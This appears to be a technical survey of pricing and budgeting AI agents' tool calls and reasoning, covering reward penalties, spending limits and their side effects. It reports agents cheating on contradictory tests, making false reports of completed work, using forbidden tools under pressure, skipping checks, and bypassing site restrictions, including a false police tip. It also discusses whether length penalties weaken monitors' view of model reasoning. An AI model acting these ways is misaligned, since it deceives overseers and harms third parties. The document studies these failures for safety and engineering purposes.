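where *δ* is 5%. The condition applies to each budget separately. With a single average, the agent could overspend on all the tight budgets and make up for it on the generous ones.

A standard method turns each condition into a price, *Λ*, which training subtracts from the reward of every rollout that goes over that budget. After each update, the price changes according to

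*Λ* ← *Λ* + *η*(*p* − *δ*),

where *p* is the share of the latest rollouts at that budget that overspent and *η* sets the speed of adjustment. The price goes up when overspending is too frequent and down when it is rarer than the target. It can't fall below zero or rise above a cap.

For the 9B model, *η* was 0.06. If 45% of rollouts overspend, the price rises by 0.06 × 0.40 = 0.024, so it would reach Dual's cap of 0.5 after about 21 such updates. But even if overspending stops completely, the price falls by only 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.003 per update, or 0.36 over all of training. Early overspending can therefore leave the price high long after the agent has improved.

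The cap prevents a success that goes over budget from scoring below a failure within budget. But once the price reaches the cap, it stays there even if the agent keeps overspending, so the method can't guarantee that it will meet its target.

The reward called Rate uses only a learned penalty for going over budget, and it did poorly, with an average regret of 7.46 points. One problem is that when every rollout in a group fails and goes over budget, which is common early in training with tight budgets, they all lose the same amount. None beats the group average, so the model learns nothing from them. Dual combines the learned penalty with Linear-Mag's penalty, which grows with the size of the overrun. With a budget of 10 steps, a failure at 12 steps loses an extra 0.10 and a failure at 19 loses an extra 0.45, so training still favours the shorter one. Dual had the lowest regret in the study,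 although Rate and Linear-Mag both did poorly alone.

The penalty learned through this process reflects how hard it is for the agent to stay within a budget, not how much harm exceeding the budget would do. A tight budget can therefore produce a high penalty even if exceeding it would hurt nobody. If whoever set the budget left out the reviewers' time, the penalty won't account for it either.

### Charging for surplus calls

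Budgets work well when a customer or developer can choose one, but the right budget often varies by question. Another group of methods uses the model's own attempts at a question to estimate how many calls it needs, then penalises any extra calls.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, introduced an early version called OTC. They multiplied the reward for a right answer by a factor that shrinks as calls increase. A wrong answer earns nothing, so an agent can't make up for one by saving calls. In the version for PPO, an older training algorithm that doesn't compare rollouts in groups, the factor is

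cos(*mπ*/(2*m* + *k*)),

where *m* is the number of calls and *k* controls how fast the factor falls. If *k* is 2, for example, a right answer earns 1 with no calls, 0.71 with one, 0.50 with two and 0.31 with four. The GRPO version instead compares each rollout with the fewest calls in any correct rollout for the same question. Wang and colleagues reported up to 68.3% fewer calls with similar accuracy.

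Later researchers questioned OTC's effect on accuracy. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports that OTC caused a 14.2% drop in exactly correct answers in one test of a 1.5B model. The comparison is loose because the paper is inconsistent about whether OTC could make one call per question or three. Chen and colleagues object more generally that a uniform penalty discourages calls on hard questions as much as on easy ones.

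Their alternative, EAPO, makes the penalty depend on how well the model is already doing on each question.

1. The model attempts the question 16 times. In at least two of those attempts, the instructions forbid tools and the software refuses to run them. These attempts reveal whether the model can manage without help.
2. The difficulty, *d*, is the share of the 16 attempts that fail.
3. The efficiency of an attempt is *e* = exp(−*s*), where *s* is the number of calls beyond the fewest in any correct attempt. An attempt without calls always has an efficiency of 1.
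4. The reward is [*d* + (1 − *d*)*e*]*R*, where *R* is the ordinary reward for the answer.

The table works through an easy question and a hard one. In both, the reward is for a correct attempt with two surplus calls.

| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts out of 16 | 14 | 2 |
| Difficulty, *d* | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Fewest calls in a correct attempt | 0 | 2 |
| Calls in this attempt | 2 | 4 |
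| Efficiency, *e* | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Reward | 0.125 + 0.875 × 0.135 = 0.24 | 0.875 + 0.125 × 0.135 = 0.89 |

Two surplus calls lower the agent's reward by 0.76 on the easy question and by 0.11 on the hard one. The penalty is therefore mild on all questions early in training, when the model fails most of them, and it grows as the model improves. The formula also lets the model learn when every attempt succeeds, which a task-only reward does not. In that case, *d* is zero and the EAPO reward equals *e*, so the attempts with the fewest calls earn the highest reward.

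Chen and colleagues tested EAPO on nine sets of mathematics and knowledge questions. Compared with ordinary GRPO, it raised average scores by 10% for Qwen2.5-3B, 7% for Qwen2.5-7B and 10% for Llama3.1-8B, in relative terms. It reduced calls by 18%, 18% and 25%, respectively.

Most of the reduction in tool calls came from knowledge questions, on which the 7B model made 2.08 calls per question instead of 2.87 and its F1 score rose from 46.8 to 51.6. EAPO did not reduce calls in mathematics, where the model made 0.99 instead of 0.96. The untrained 7B model could solve 90.2% of the grade-school problems without tools, yet after EAPO it made 1.01 calls per problem to solve 92.0%. EAPO should have removed these calls. Zeng and colleagues' fixed penalty per call removed most such calls in another 7B model.

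One possible reason is that EAPO's attempts without tools come from a different prompt. The model may learn to answer directly when the instructions forbid tools and keep calling them when the instructions allow them. Chen and colleagues did not test this. They note that existing tests contain mostly hard questions, which makes it difficult to study needless calls on easy ones.

The higher scores also come partly from a feature of EAPO other than the penalty, which makes the model learn more from words it was unsure about in correct attempts. Without that feature, the 7B model's score fell by 2.7 points on one set of knowledge questions and 3.4 points on one set of mathematics problems.

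### Leaving room to explore

Penalising every call beyond the minimum assumes that a good agent could have known the minimum in advance. In practice, an agent often has to look around before it finds the right document or account. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, allow for this by giving the agent some slack. They trained models on 20 live simulated services, including a bank, a calendar and a shop, with 343 tools between them. Part of the reward depends on covering all the necessary steps, which encourages an agent to make extra calls in the hope that some will count. The penalty works against this:

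−0.5 × max(0, *n* − *B*)/*B*.

Here *n* is the number of calls the agent makes and *B* is one and a half times the number in a known solution, rounded up. If the known solution takes four calls, the agent can make six without penalty. At nine calls the penalty is 0.25, which is scaled down to about 0.04 in the overall reward.

Abdelaziz and colleagues then trained a 4B model with no slack and again with no penalty at all.

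| Training | Multi-step function calls | Customer service | Separate tool skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8 | 25.0 | 76.7 |
| Penalty with slack | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| Penalty without slack | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |
| No penalty | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |

On the first two tests, the penalty without slack produced worse results than no penalty. It apparently started too early and discouraged calls that the agent needed, much as medical charges in the RAND experiment discouraged useful visits. Such a penalty may also discourage safety checks. The evidence comes from one small model, so the exact differences may not hold for others.

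The training data also included 1,122 requests that needed no action, about 8% of the total. On these, the agent scored 1 if it made no calls and 0 otherwise. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that coding agents lack this kind of practice, though Abdelaziz and colleagues did not measure its effect separately.

The allowance can be based on a known solution only if one is available. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead has another model estimate the allowance. Before training, that model reduces a record of a successful attempt to its essential steps and counts them. The count becomes the task's fixed reference budget, whereas OTC and EAPO use the fewest calls in the model's own correct attempts. Their standard can therefore get stricter as the model makes fewer calls. A lucky guess with no calls can set it at zero, which makes careful attempts that use calls look wasteful.

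CARE-PO measures a rollout's cost in reference budgets. One call adds a third of a budget to a task that needs three calls and a tenth to a task that needs ten. A call that repeats an earlier one counts twice, and missing evidence adds to the cost as well, so an agent gains nothing by skipping a search it needed. The reward is then the value of the result multiplied by

1 + 0.5 tanh(*γ*(1 − *u*)),

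where *u* is the cost and *γ* controls how sharply the reward changes near the reference budget. The factor always lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and it equals 1 when the agent spends exactly one reference budget. During training, a tag in the instructions asks for low or high effort, with a larger *γ* for low effort. A user can later choose between the two settings without retraining the model.

Ye and colleagues examined 221 rollouts by untrained 9B and 27B models on GAIA, a set of long research tasks, and judged that 68% of all calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence for the answer. They judged this in hindsight, so not all of those calls were avoidable. They then trained models of three sizes at two effort settings each. Five of the six combinations solved more GAIA tasks with fewer calls, and the sixth solved as many with 58.6% fewer calls. On four other sets of questions,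 the 4B and 27B models kept or improved their success rates, but the 9B model lost accuracy at both settings.

### Choosing the size of the charge

In *Learning When to Use Tools*, a Stanford student project, Srinivasan works out how much a developer should deduct from the reward for a tool call, using a setting simple enough to check the answer. The agent is a tiny network rather than a language model, and it can either answer at once or use a calculator or a lookup tool first. It succeeds almost every time with the right tool, but without it succeeds on 90% of easy tasks, 50% of medium ones and 10% of hard ones.

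When the training reward depended only on success and a tiny penalty for every step, the agent made 1.32 tool calls per task and was right 99.7% of the time. With a penalty of 0.05 per call, it made 1.00 calls per task and was right 98.5% of the time. Srinivasan then tried a range of penalties and scored every agent by its accuracy minus 0.10 for each call. The agent trained with a penalty of 0.10 scored best. It stopped using tools on easy tasks, where they add only 10 percentage points of accuracy, and kept using them on the others. With a penalty of 1, the agent never used a tool, and its accuracy fell to 53.5%.

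The best training charge was the actual cost of a call, as economic theory would predict. A higher charge makes the agent skip calls that are worth their cost. Outside a toy setting, the right charge is hard to set because nobody knows the full cost of a search or half an hour of a reviewer's time in units of task success.

When Srinivasan replaced the penalty with a bonus of 0.1 for each call to a suitable tool, the agent exploited the bonus by making 8.1 calls per task, close to the limit of ten steps.

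*Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) compares ways of training a model for both correctness and tool efficiency. The paper's own method prioritizes correctness. Three standard algorithms could reduce tool calls faster, but their accuracy was lower or less stable.

### When reward alone did not teach the budget

A small model may not learn to follow a budget from reward at all. In *Budget-Conditioned Tool Use for Countdown Reasoning*, another Stanford student project, De Donno trained a 0.5B model on puzzles that required combining three or four numbers to reach a target. The model could run Python to test its ideas, and the instructions set a maximum of zero to three runs. A correct answer added 1 to the reward, and each run over the maximum subtracted 0.8.

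Before this training, the model ran Python in every attempt, 3.3 times on average. Afterwards it never ran Python, whatever the stated maximum. When De Donno added a small bonus for productive runs within the budget, the model ran Python once in every attempt. Enforcing the maximum during training, with no penalty, led to an average of about 1.8 runs whether the stated maximum was zero or three.

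Two other methods did make the number of runs depend on the budget. The first trained the model to imitate worked examples in which the number of runs matched the stated maximum. Given maximums of zero, one, two and three, the model then averaged 0, 1.00, 1.89 and 2.67 runs. The second used a model trained without any charge, and the software enforced a limit while the model worked. The model's accuracy rose from 18% with no runs to 41% with up to four, and most of the gain came from the first two.

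Dropping the tool was a reasonable response to the reward, even though it looks like a failure to learn. A similar model trained without Python solved about 48% of the puzzles, at least as many as the model that used it freely. Since running Python brought no overall advantage, any chance of a penalty was enough reason to avoid it. In AppWorld, by contrast, an agent can't complete a task without calling the apps, so a model that stopped acting would lose every reward. That difference may explain why Lamb and colleagues could teach budgets through reward alone and De Donno could not, although Lamb and colleagues' models were also at least eight times larger.

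## What goes wrong when acting is made expensive

De Donno's model gave up Python and solved the puzzles about as well without it. A charge does more harm when it discourages an action that protects someone other than the agent.

### A check that nobody pays for

Suppose an agent can check its work before handing it over. On a scale where a finished task is worth 1, the agent loses 0.05 by running the check, which catches an error in 4% of cases. If the agent loses 1 for an uncaught error, the check saves it 0.04 on average, so it does better to skip the check. But the owner might lose 5 from the same error, for instance because a wrong invoice goes out to customers. The check is then worth 0.04 × 5 = 0.20 to the owner, four times what the agent loses by running it.

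A uniform charge on every action also discourages useful ones, such as reading a file before editing it, asking the user what they meant, and reporting that something looks wrong. Reports are the easiest to discourage because they often don't help the agent pass its tests, so even a tiny charge is a reason to leave them out. Patients in the RAND experiment who had to pay part of their medical bills likewise cut back on useful care as well as useless care.

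A developer can exempt checks from the charge, or keep the charge and deduct 5 for each error. Either change makes the first check worthwhile to the agent. But suppose a second check would catch a further error in only 0.5% of cases. That check is worth 0.025 to the owner, which is less than it costs. An agent whose checks are exempt will run it anyway, while one that faces the charge and the deduction will skip it. The deduction is therefore more precise, but someone has to estimate the harm of an error first.

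Even when the reward penalties are set correctly, the training algorithm can teach a model to skip worthwhile checks. Suppose eight rollouts all finish the task, four with a check and four without. The check subtracts 0.05 from the reward, and each unchecked rollout has a 4% chance of an error that subtracts 5. In 85% of such groups (0.96⁴) no error occurs, so the checked rollouts score 0.95 and the others score 1. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which is only 0.025 here, so the checked rollouts get an advantage of −1. When there is one error, the standard deviation is about 1.64 and the checked rollouts get an advantage of only about +0.37. On average, training therefore pushes the model away from checking, even though the expected reward is 0.95 with the check and 0.80 without it. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation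 fixes this. The distortion is also smaller when rewards vary for other reasons, as they usually do.

### Do agents really check less?

In *Side effects of length penalty in RL* (2026), Luc Feron and a colleague trained the small model Qwen3-4B on mathematics with a reward that fell as correct answers got longer. They then asked the original and trained models to count the spelling errors in a long text with one misspelt word. The original model usually checked the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. The trained model was right 84% of the time, and in half of its wrong answers it had judged whole paragraphs at once. The drop is probably real, but 100 attempts per model are too few to be certain. The trained model returned to the careful method when told to work step by step, so the penalty had changed its default approach without removing the ability.

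They also asked models to move one function within a block of code and return all of the code. On two of these tasks, a more heavily penalised version often left out the code after the function, and its reasoning didn't mention the omission. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later part needed editing, the model included that part and its accuracy recovered. The model was saving effort by skipping code it only had to copy, but a user who pasted in the result would still have lost that code.

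Strict time limits can also keep agents from checking their work. In *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026), coding agents wrote tests for existing programs. With 60 seconds, the average pass rate was 10.5% for Java and 5.5% for Python, because agents often ran out of time before they could run and fix their tests. With ten minutes, both rates were above 91%. Tight limits may affect stronger agents less. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) asked agents to build code that checks other code. Two open-weight agents submitted something on 95% of tasks when they had 50 steps, but on only 68% and 77% when they had 30. GPT-5.6 Sol did equally well at every step limit.

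### Conduct under pressure

Scarcity might also make an agent more willing to break rules. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 979 simulated scenarios. In each one, the agent had two tools that could supposedly finish the job. The instructions forbade one and described the harm it would do. The other was safe but always returned an error. If the agent kept avoiding the forbidden tool, it received up to twelve increasingly insistent messages applying one of six kinds of pressure. Time pressure, for example, brought the deadline forward from months away to less than an hour. Resource pressure raised the cost of tool calls until only one call remained, and cut computing power, memory and other resources.

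The table shows the share of scenarios in which an agent used the forbidden tool at least once.

| Model | Without pressure | With pressure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% |

All six kinds of pressure increased misconduct, so scarcity had no special effect. The comparison probably overstates the effect of the pressure messages, because a single use of the forbidden tool counted as misconduct, and an agent had up to 156 turns with pressure but only up to 12 without it. But many agents used the forbidden tool immediately after a message, which suggests the messages did matter. The test can't isolate the effect of a price, because the cost of calls rose along with other shortages. An agent whose only safe tool never works is also in a much worse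 position than one that pays a cent per search.

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, studied agents whose rules conflicted with their goals, such as an agent that was forbidden to fly but had a deadline only a flight could meet. GPT-4o's average compliance with its rules fell from 71% under low pressure to 55% under high pressure, while its success rate rose from 61% to 69%. Stating the rules more prominently helped a Qwen model but not GPT-4o.

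These are older models, and newer ones differ widely. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, again with six kinds of pressure, including a quota on queries. Another model compared what each agent reported with what it had done. Claude Opus 5 made no misleading reports in 472 judged runs. The rate was 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra, 15.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota without deleting any emails, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. For most models, though, more misleading reports came from tasks where a supposed authority gave a conflicting order than from tasks with quotas.

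Unclear instructions may contribute more to cheating than pressure does. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) used 20 small coding tasks, each with a test that contradicted its written specification. Two Claude models never cheated to pass, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of runs. Repeated failure and a threat of shutdown had no effect that survived correction for multiple comparisons. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification took priority over the tests, none of the seven models cheated in 280 runs. They didn't test a shortage of time or money in these coding tasks.

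Pressure can make a model more likely to ask for help. *GAIN* (2026) tests decisions where a rule conflicts with a goal. GPT-5 referred 31% of these decisions to a person when it was not under pressure, and between 54% and 72% when it was. Charging a model for asking could discourage it from doing so.

### Shorter reasoning and the people who monitor it

Developers look for misconduct partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. A charge on tokens could shorten that reasoning and remove the evidence they need. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, found that longer reasoning tends to be easier to monitor. It measured this by multiplying the share of bad cases that a monitor catches by the share of harmless cases that it correctly clears. But this finding comes from varying how long models think, which is different from training them to write less.

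Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested the effect of training directly. They trained three models on mathematics with three kinds of length pressure: a cut-off, a target length in the prompt, and a reward for being shorter than other attempts at the same problem. To measure how faithfully the reasoning reflected a model's decisions, they had other models predict its answer to a related question, with and without seeing its reasoning on the first one. The score is

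(*a*₁ − *a*₀)/(1 − *a*₀),

where *a*₀ is the accuracy of the predictions without the reasoning and *a*₁ is their accuracy with it. If the reasoning raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the score is 30%.

| Model and length pressure | Reduction in reasoning | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, cut-off | 42% | No loss |
| Olmo3-7B, cut-off | 29% | No loss |
| Qwen3-8B, reward for being shorter | 65% | Rose from 29.8% to 33.1% |
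| Qwen3-4B, reward for being shorter | 75% | Fell from 32.7% to 23.0% |
| Olmo3-7B, target length | About 70% | Fell from 38.4% to about 21% |

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 combinations of model and training, mainly because the models' answers became less consistent. The original Olmo3-7B, for example, predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range. After training with a medium target length, it did so in only 91% of attempts, and it also predicted diabetes for about a quarter of patients with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented glucose as the main risk factor, but that no longer helped predict its answer.

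Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that a user's opinion or a misleading cue had swayed the answer. The monitor mostly still could, although its performance could decline when training removed a very large share of the original reasoning.

Feron and a colleague even found that stronger length penalties made models more likely to acknowledge in their reasoning that they had relied on a hint. They used multiple-choice questions that included a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. An earlier study had found the opposite, largely because it counted any mention of the hint as an acknowledgment, even if the model went on to say that it would think for itself. Consistent with Feron's result, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) report in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* that allowing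 longer responses during training may reduce the gains in monitorability that training otherwise brings.

Length penalties can do other damage. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that compressing reasoning often made models less safe or more prone to invent facts, even when they stayed accurate. A method designed to avoid these problems shortened reasoning by 19.3% with much less damage.

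Moderate penalties therefore seem unlikely to stop a monitor from working, at least in the small models used in these training studies. But most of the tests involved answering questions, and a monitor also needs to notice work that an agent has left undone. When Feron and the colleague had a second model read the reasoning from the code task, it could not detect that the first model had decided to leave code out.

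### Hurrying near a perceived limit

An agent may cut corners because it underestimates how much room it has left. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes this in Devin, the company's coding agent. A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can read at once. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated that it was near the end of its window, it took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished, sometimes with plenty of space left. Its estimates of the remaining tokens were very precise but consistently too low. The error in *BAGEN* has the opposite effect, because models that underestimated how much more they would need had a reason to keep going for too long.

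Cognition added reminders at the beginning and end of the prompt to stop the model from wrapping up early. It found a better solution in enabling a context window of one million tokens but letting the agent use only 200,000. The model then behaved as if it had plenty of room. Cognition published no figures for this effect, which it reported for one model from 2025.

*SWE-Marathon* (2026), a test of very long programming jobs, includes a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 was near the end of its budget and had passed 778 of 780 visible tests for a compiler. It submitted the work as final and scored zero because of the two failures. It stopped voluntarily, but a single run can't show that the budget was the reason.

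The experiments with time and step limits don't settle the matter either, because they changed how much the agents could actually do. A controlled test would keep the true limit the same and change only what the agent is told. For example, three copies of an agent could each have 100,000 tokens left, while their displays showed 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000. If the first copy ran fewer checks and left more work unfinished than the others, the displayed limit would be the cause.

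### When use moves to something unpriced

When using one resource counts against an agent, it has a reason to use another that doesn't. For example, Lamb and colleagues' agents bundled calls to save steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote more notes to files as its context window got shorter, and Cognition sometimes saw it use more tokens on summaries than on the problem.

Charging an agent for one action can raise the total cost if the agent switches to another action it isn't charged for. Suppose an agent can find a fact by running a search that costs five cents or by asking the user, who needs two minutes to reply. At $80 an hour, those two minutes are worth $2.67. If the agent is charged for searches but not for questions, it will ask the user, saving five cents but using $2.67 of the user's time.

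This complicates the case for exempting questions. A question is worth $2.67 if it removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying data worth $5,000, but not if a search would answer it. One solution is to charge for routine questions at roughly the value of the user's time and leave questions free before actions that are hard to undo. Free checks have a similar loophole, because an agent could learn to present ordinary searches as checks. Exempting checks is safer if the exemption covers only a fixed number of actions that the software can recognise, such as running the project's tests.

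### Remedies and the evidence for them

| Problem | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The charge discourages useful actions | Charge only for actions beyond an allowance | Tested on small models. Abdelaziz and colleagues' penalty worked better with slack, and a cut-off shortened reasoning without loss in two of Lewis-Lim and colleagues' three models |
| The agent skips checks and questions | Exempt them from the charge | Not tested separately, though Ye and colleagues' reward penalised missing evidence |
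| The agent ignores harm to others | Deduct the harm as well as the computing cost | Srinivasan's toy agent did best when the charge matched the true cost of a call, but that test didn't include harm to others |
| The agent breaks a rule to finish | State which instruction takes priority | Ended cheating in all 280 of Ozer and Nti's runs |
| Pressure affects the agent's plans | Hide urgency and tool failures from the part that plans | Under high pressure, raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's compliance from 47% to 56% and GPT-4o's from 55% to 56% in Jiang and Tang's tests |
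| The agent hurries | Show it a larger window than it may use | Cognition's experience with one model, without figures |
| The agent runs out of budget or hides a failure | Reward an early report that the budget is too small | Tested only in part. Lin and colleagues trained a small model to judge feasibility, but from recorded attempts |

Showing agents their budget helped them in the Budget Tracker experiments, but it could conflict with hiding pressure from the planner. A developer could show the remaining budget without urgent language, but Jiang and Tang didn't test that combination.

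The reward for an early report should match what stopping saves. Suppose success is worth $10 and finishing the attempt would cost another $2. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of success is below 20%. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, an honest report at that point should earn 0.2. When there is only $1 left to spend, it should earn 0.1, so the agent gains more by reporting early. A false claim of success should score below an honest failure, or the agent will have a reason to bluff.

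A reward that is too high would teach the agent to give up on tasks it could finish, as happened with Gate-Neg, where compliance rose and successes fell. The agent also needs a realistic estimate of its chances, which the models in *BAGEN* often lacked until late in a failing attempt. A fair test would mix tasks that fit the budget with tasks that don't, and count wrong reports on both. Both are needed because agents that are offered the option to stop can abandon work that still needs doing, as they did with half-fixed bugs.

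## Metering and spending limits in deployed agents

Most people who run an agent can't retrain it. They can give it a spending limit, but agents that could see their budgets still exceeded them, and even the agents that Lamb and colleagues trained to keep to a budget sometimes overspent. To guarantee that an agent stays within its limit, they need software outside the agent that checks each action before it runs. The same software can meter the agent by recording what each action uses and attributing that use to a task and a payer.

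Amazon Web Services' *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* advises customers to keep cost controls outside the agent's loop, so that a manipulated prompt can't get the agent past its budget, and to check the limits before each call instead of sending an alert afterwards. It also warns against assuming that an agent must have either very little freedom or an unlimited budget.

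### Checking an action before it runs

The procedure below puts AWS's controls in order and adds some steps. The percentages are illustrative.

1. Label the action with the task it belongs to and the account that pays. Helper agents and retries keep the original task's label, because a new label would give them a fresh allowance.
2. Check that the agent has permission for this kind of action, whatever it costs.
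3. Work out the most that the action could cost, and set that amount aside from every allowance it draws on.
4. When spending reaches 70% of an allowance, warn the agent and the person responsible for it.
5. At 85%, slow down by spacing out the calls or running fewer tasks at once.
6. At 95%, pause and ask a person whether to extend the allowance.
7. Stop if the next action doesn't fit within what is left. Keep back enough for the agent to save its work and report what it hasn't finished.
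8. After each action, record the actual cost and release the rest of the money set aside.

The software sets money aside because the exact cost of a call isn't known until it ends. At the Claude Opus 5.5 prices given earlier, a call that reads 50,000 tokens and may write up to 10,000 could cost up to 40 cents, with 20 cents for reading and up to 20 cents for writing. If it writes only 2,000 tokens, it costs 24 cents, and the software releases the other 16 cents it had set aside.

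Setting money aside before each call also matters when many tasks share an allowance. Suppose a $1,000 allowance has 40 cents left, and 200 tasks check the balance at the same moment before each making a 40-cent call. If the software only compares each call's price with the balance, all 200 calls go ahead and spending exceeds the limit by $79.60. If it sets money aside for each call in turn, only one goes ahead.

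The milder responses come first because an agent that stops at $20 may lose $20 of work, while a warning costs almost nothing. But a warning to the agent helps only if the agent responds to budgets. AWS recommends slowing the agent down when heavy use continues across many sessions, and cutting it off when a single session is out of control. Slowing a loop doesn't make it any more useful, but it gives somebody more time to notice it.

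AWS's approval step covers changes to the agent, such as giving it an expensive tool or a costlier model, rather than single actions. Asking a person to approve every action would cost too much, because a two-minute question uses $2.67 of their time, more than six times the price of a 40-cent call. It makes sense to ask only about a larger extension.

Suppose an agent has spent $19 on a job worth $50 and needs another $10 to finish it. The $19 is gone either way, so the extension is worthwhile if it gives the job at least a 20% chance of success. The agent is a poor source for that estimate, since the models in *BAGEN* were slow to recognise failure. The number of tests that have started to pass since the last warning is probably a better guide.

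### A loop of 40-cent calls

Suppose an agent gets stuck and keeps making the same failed call at 40 cents a time. With a limit of $20 per task, the warning at 70% comes after 35 calls, and the limit stops the agent after 50.

The limit allows 50 calls only if the price per call stays the same, but an agent's conversation usually grows. If each call adds 2,000 tokens that every later call has to reread, the price rises by 0.8 cents with each call (without caching), and the limit stops the agent after 36 calls. Because these costs compound, AWS suggests limiting how fast the text grows and having the agent summarise it when it gets too long. It also recommends a separate cap on tool calls, since each one can incur both a fee from an outside service and a charge for the tokens in the result.

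Software can stop a loop sooner by checking for repetition. Stopping after ten identical calls in a row would limit the loss to $4. Bai and colleagues found that agents often repeat file actions in ordinary work, so the threshold can't be very low.

A spending limit on each task doesn't cap total spending, because the number of tasks can grow. Suppose a scheduling fault starts 200 copies of the same looping job. Each copy stays within its $20 limit, but together they spend $4,000. If each call costs $0.40 and takes 30 seconds, this happens in 25 minutes, long before anyone reads a daily report. A shared limit of $1,000 a day would stop all the copies after 2,500 calls, or just over six minutes.

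Once the loops have used up the shared $1,000 allowance, useful agents that rely on it can't run until the next day. One heavy user can use up a company's pooled Copilot credits in the same way. A limit of $100 for each user would stop the 200 copies after 250 calls and leave $900 for other people.

| Limit | Illustrative setting | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per action | $1 | A single call that reads an enormous file | The loop of 40-cent calls |
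| Per task | $20 | The loop, after 50 calls | 200 loops at once, or a failed job that restarts as a new task |
| Per day, for one application | $1,000 | The 200 loops, after 2,500 calls | Waste of $900 every day, or two bursts of $1,000 on either side of midnight |
| Per month, for the organisation | $20,000 | Waste of $900 a day, on the 23rd day | One faulty project that uses up every other team's allowance |

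AWS's guidance lists limits per cycle, per task and per day, and describes the per-cycle limit as the one that catches runaway loops. If a cycle means one round of the agent's loop, that limit works only when a single round is expensive. Each round of the 40-cent loop looks normal, so catching it takes a count of rounds or a running total, and AWS recommends both for automatic cutoffs. A company with several applications also needs the limit in the last row, since ten applications that each stay within $1,000 a day can together spend $300,000 in a month.

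All these amounts depend on what normal work costs. An operator can estimate that by running the agent on typical tasks with a loose limit and looking at the most expensive successes. If nearly every useful job finishes for less than $8, a $20 limit will rarely interrupt one. A $5 limit would save money on the loops, but it would also stop many useful jobs that were close to finishing and waste the work already done.

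### What a meter shows and what it misses

A meter records which task made each call, when, with which tool and on whose account, so an overseer can spot problems before the bill arrives. AWS recommends a dashboard that shows how much of each budget the agents have used and how often the software has slowed or stopped them. If the software normally stops two tasks a day and has stopped thirty by noon, something has probably broken. Continued spending on a job that ended yesterday and calls to a tool that a job shouldn't need are also worth checking, even if the amounts are tiny.

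Records also let people check what agents did in the past. In 2026 Anthropic checked which of its past test runs had reached the internet when they should have been offline. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), its staff first searched about 141,000 transcripts from security tests in which they thought the model could have had internet access. They missed some runs that also had access, and found them in August only while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet use such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This wider search found no further incidents of similar severity.

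The transcripts made the second search possible, but somebody still had to know where to look. A meter that counted each run's outside requests could have made the search much easier. A run that should be offline should have a count of zero, so any other number is a reason to investigate.

A spending record can't show whether the money was well spent. Two jobs may each cost $3, but one might fix a bug while the other changes code that was already correct. Telling them apart requires checking the results.

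The price of an action also doesn't indicate how much harm it could do. At $20 per million tokens, a 60-token message costs about an eighth of a cent to write, so an agent with a $20 allowance could write more than 16,000 of them before reaching its limit. A single message sent to the wrong person might do more damage than the loop.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic disclosed a case of this kind on 9 October 2026 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US federal, state and local government agencies. In some cases, a model submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. In others, it worked around a restriction to reach data protected by an access token or a fee. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact, and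 it notified each of the agencies.

The best-documented case began with an automated test on 18 July. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone nearby who matched the description, although the site contained no description of the killer.

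The police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to the Associated Press in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip marked as spam in the website's records and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, and it is changing its training to make the behaviour less likely. Southern (2026) also reported the suspension in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

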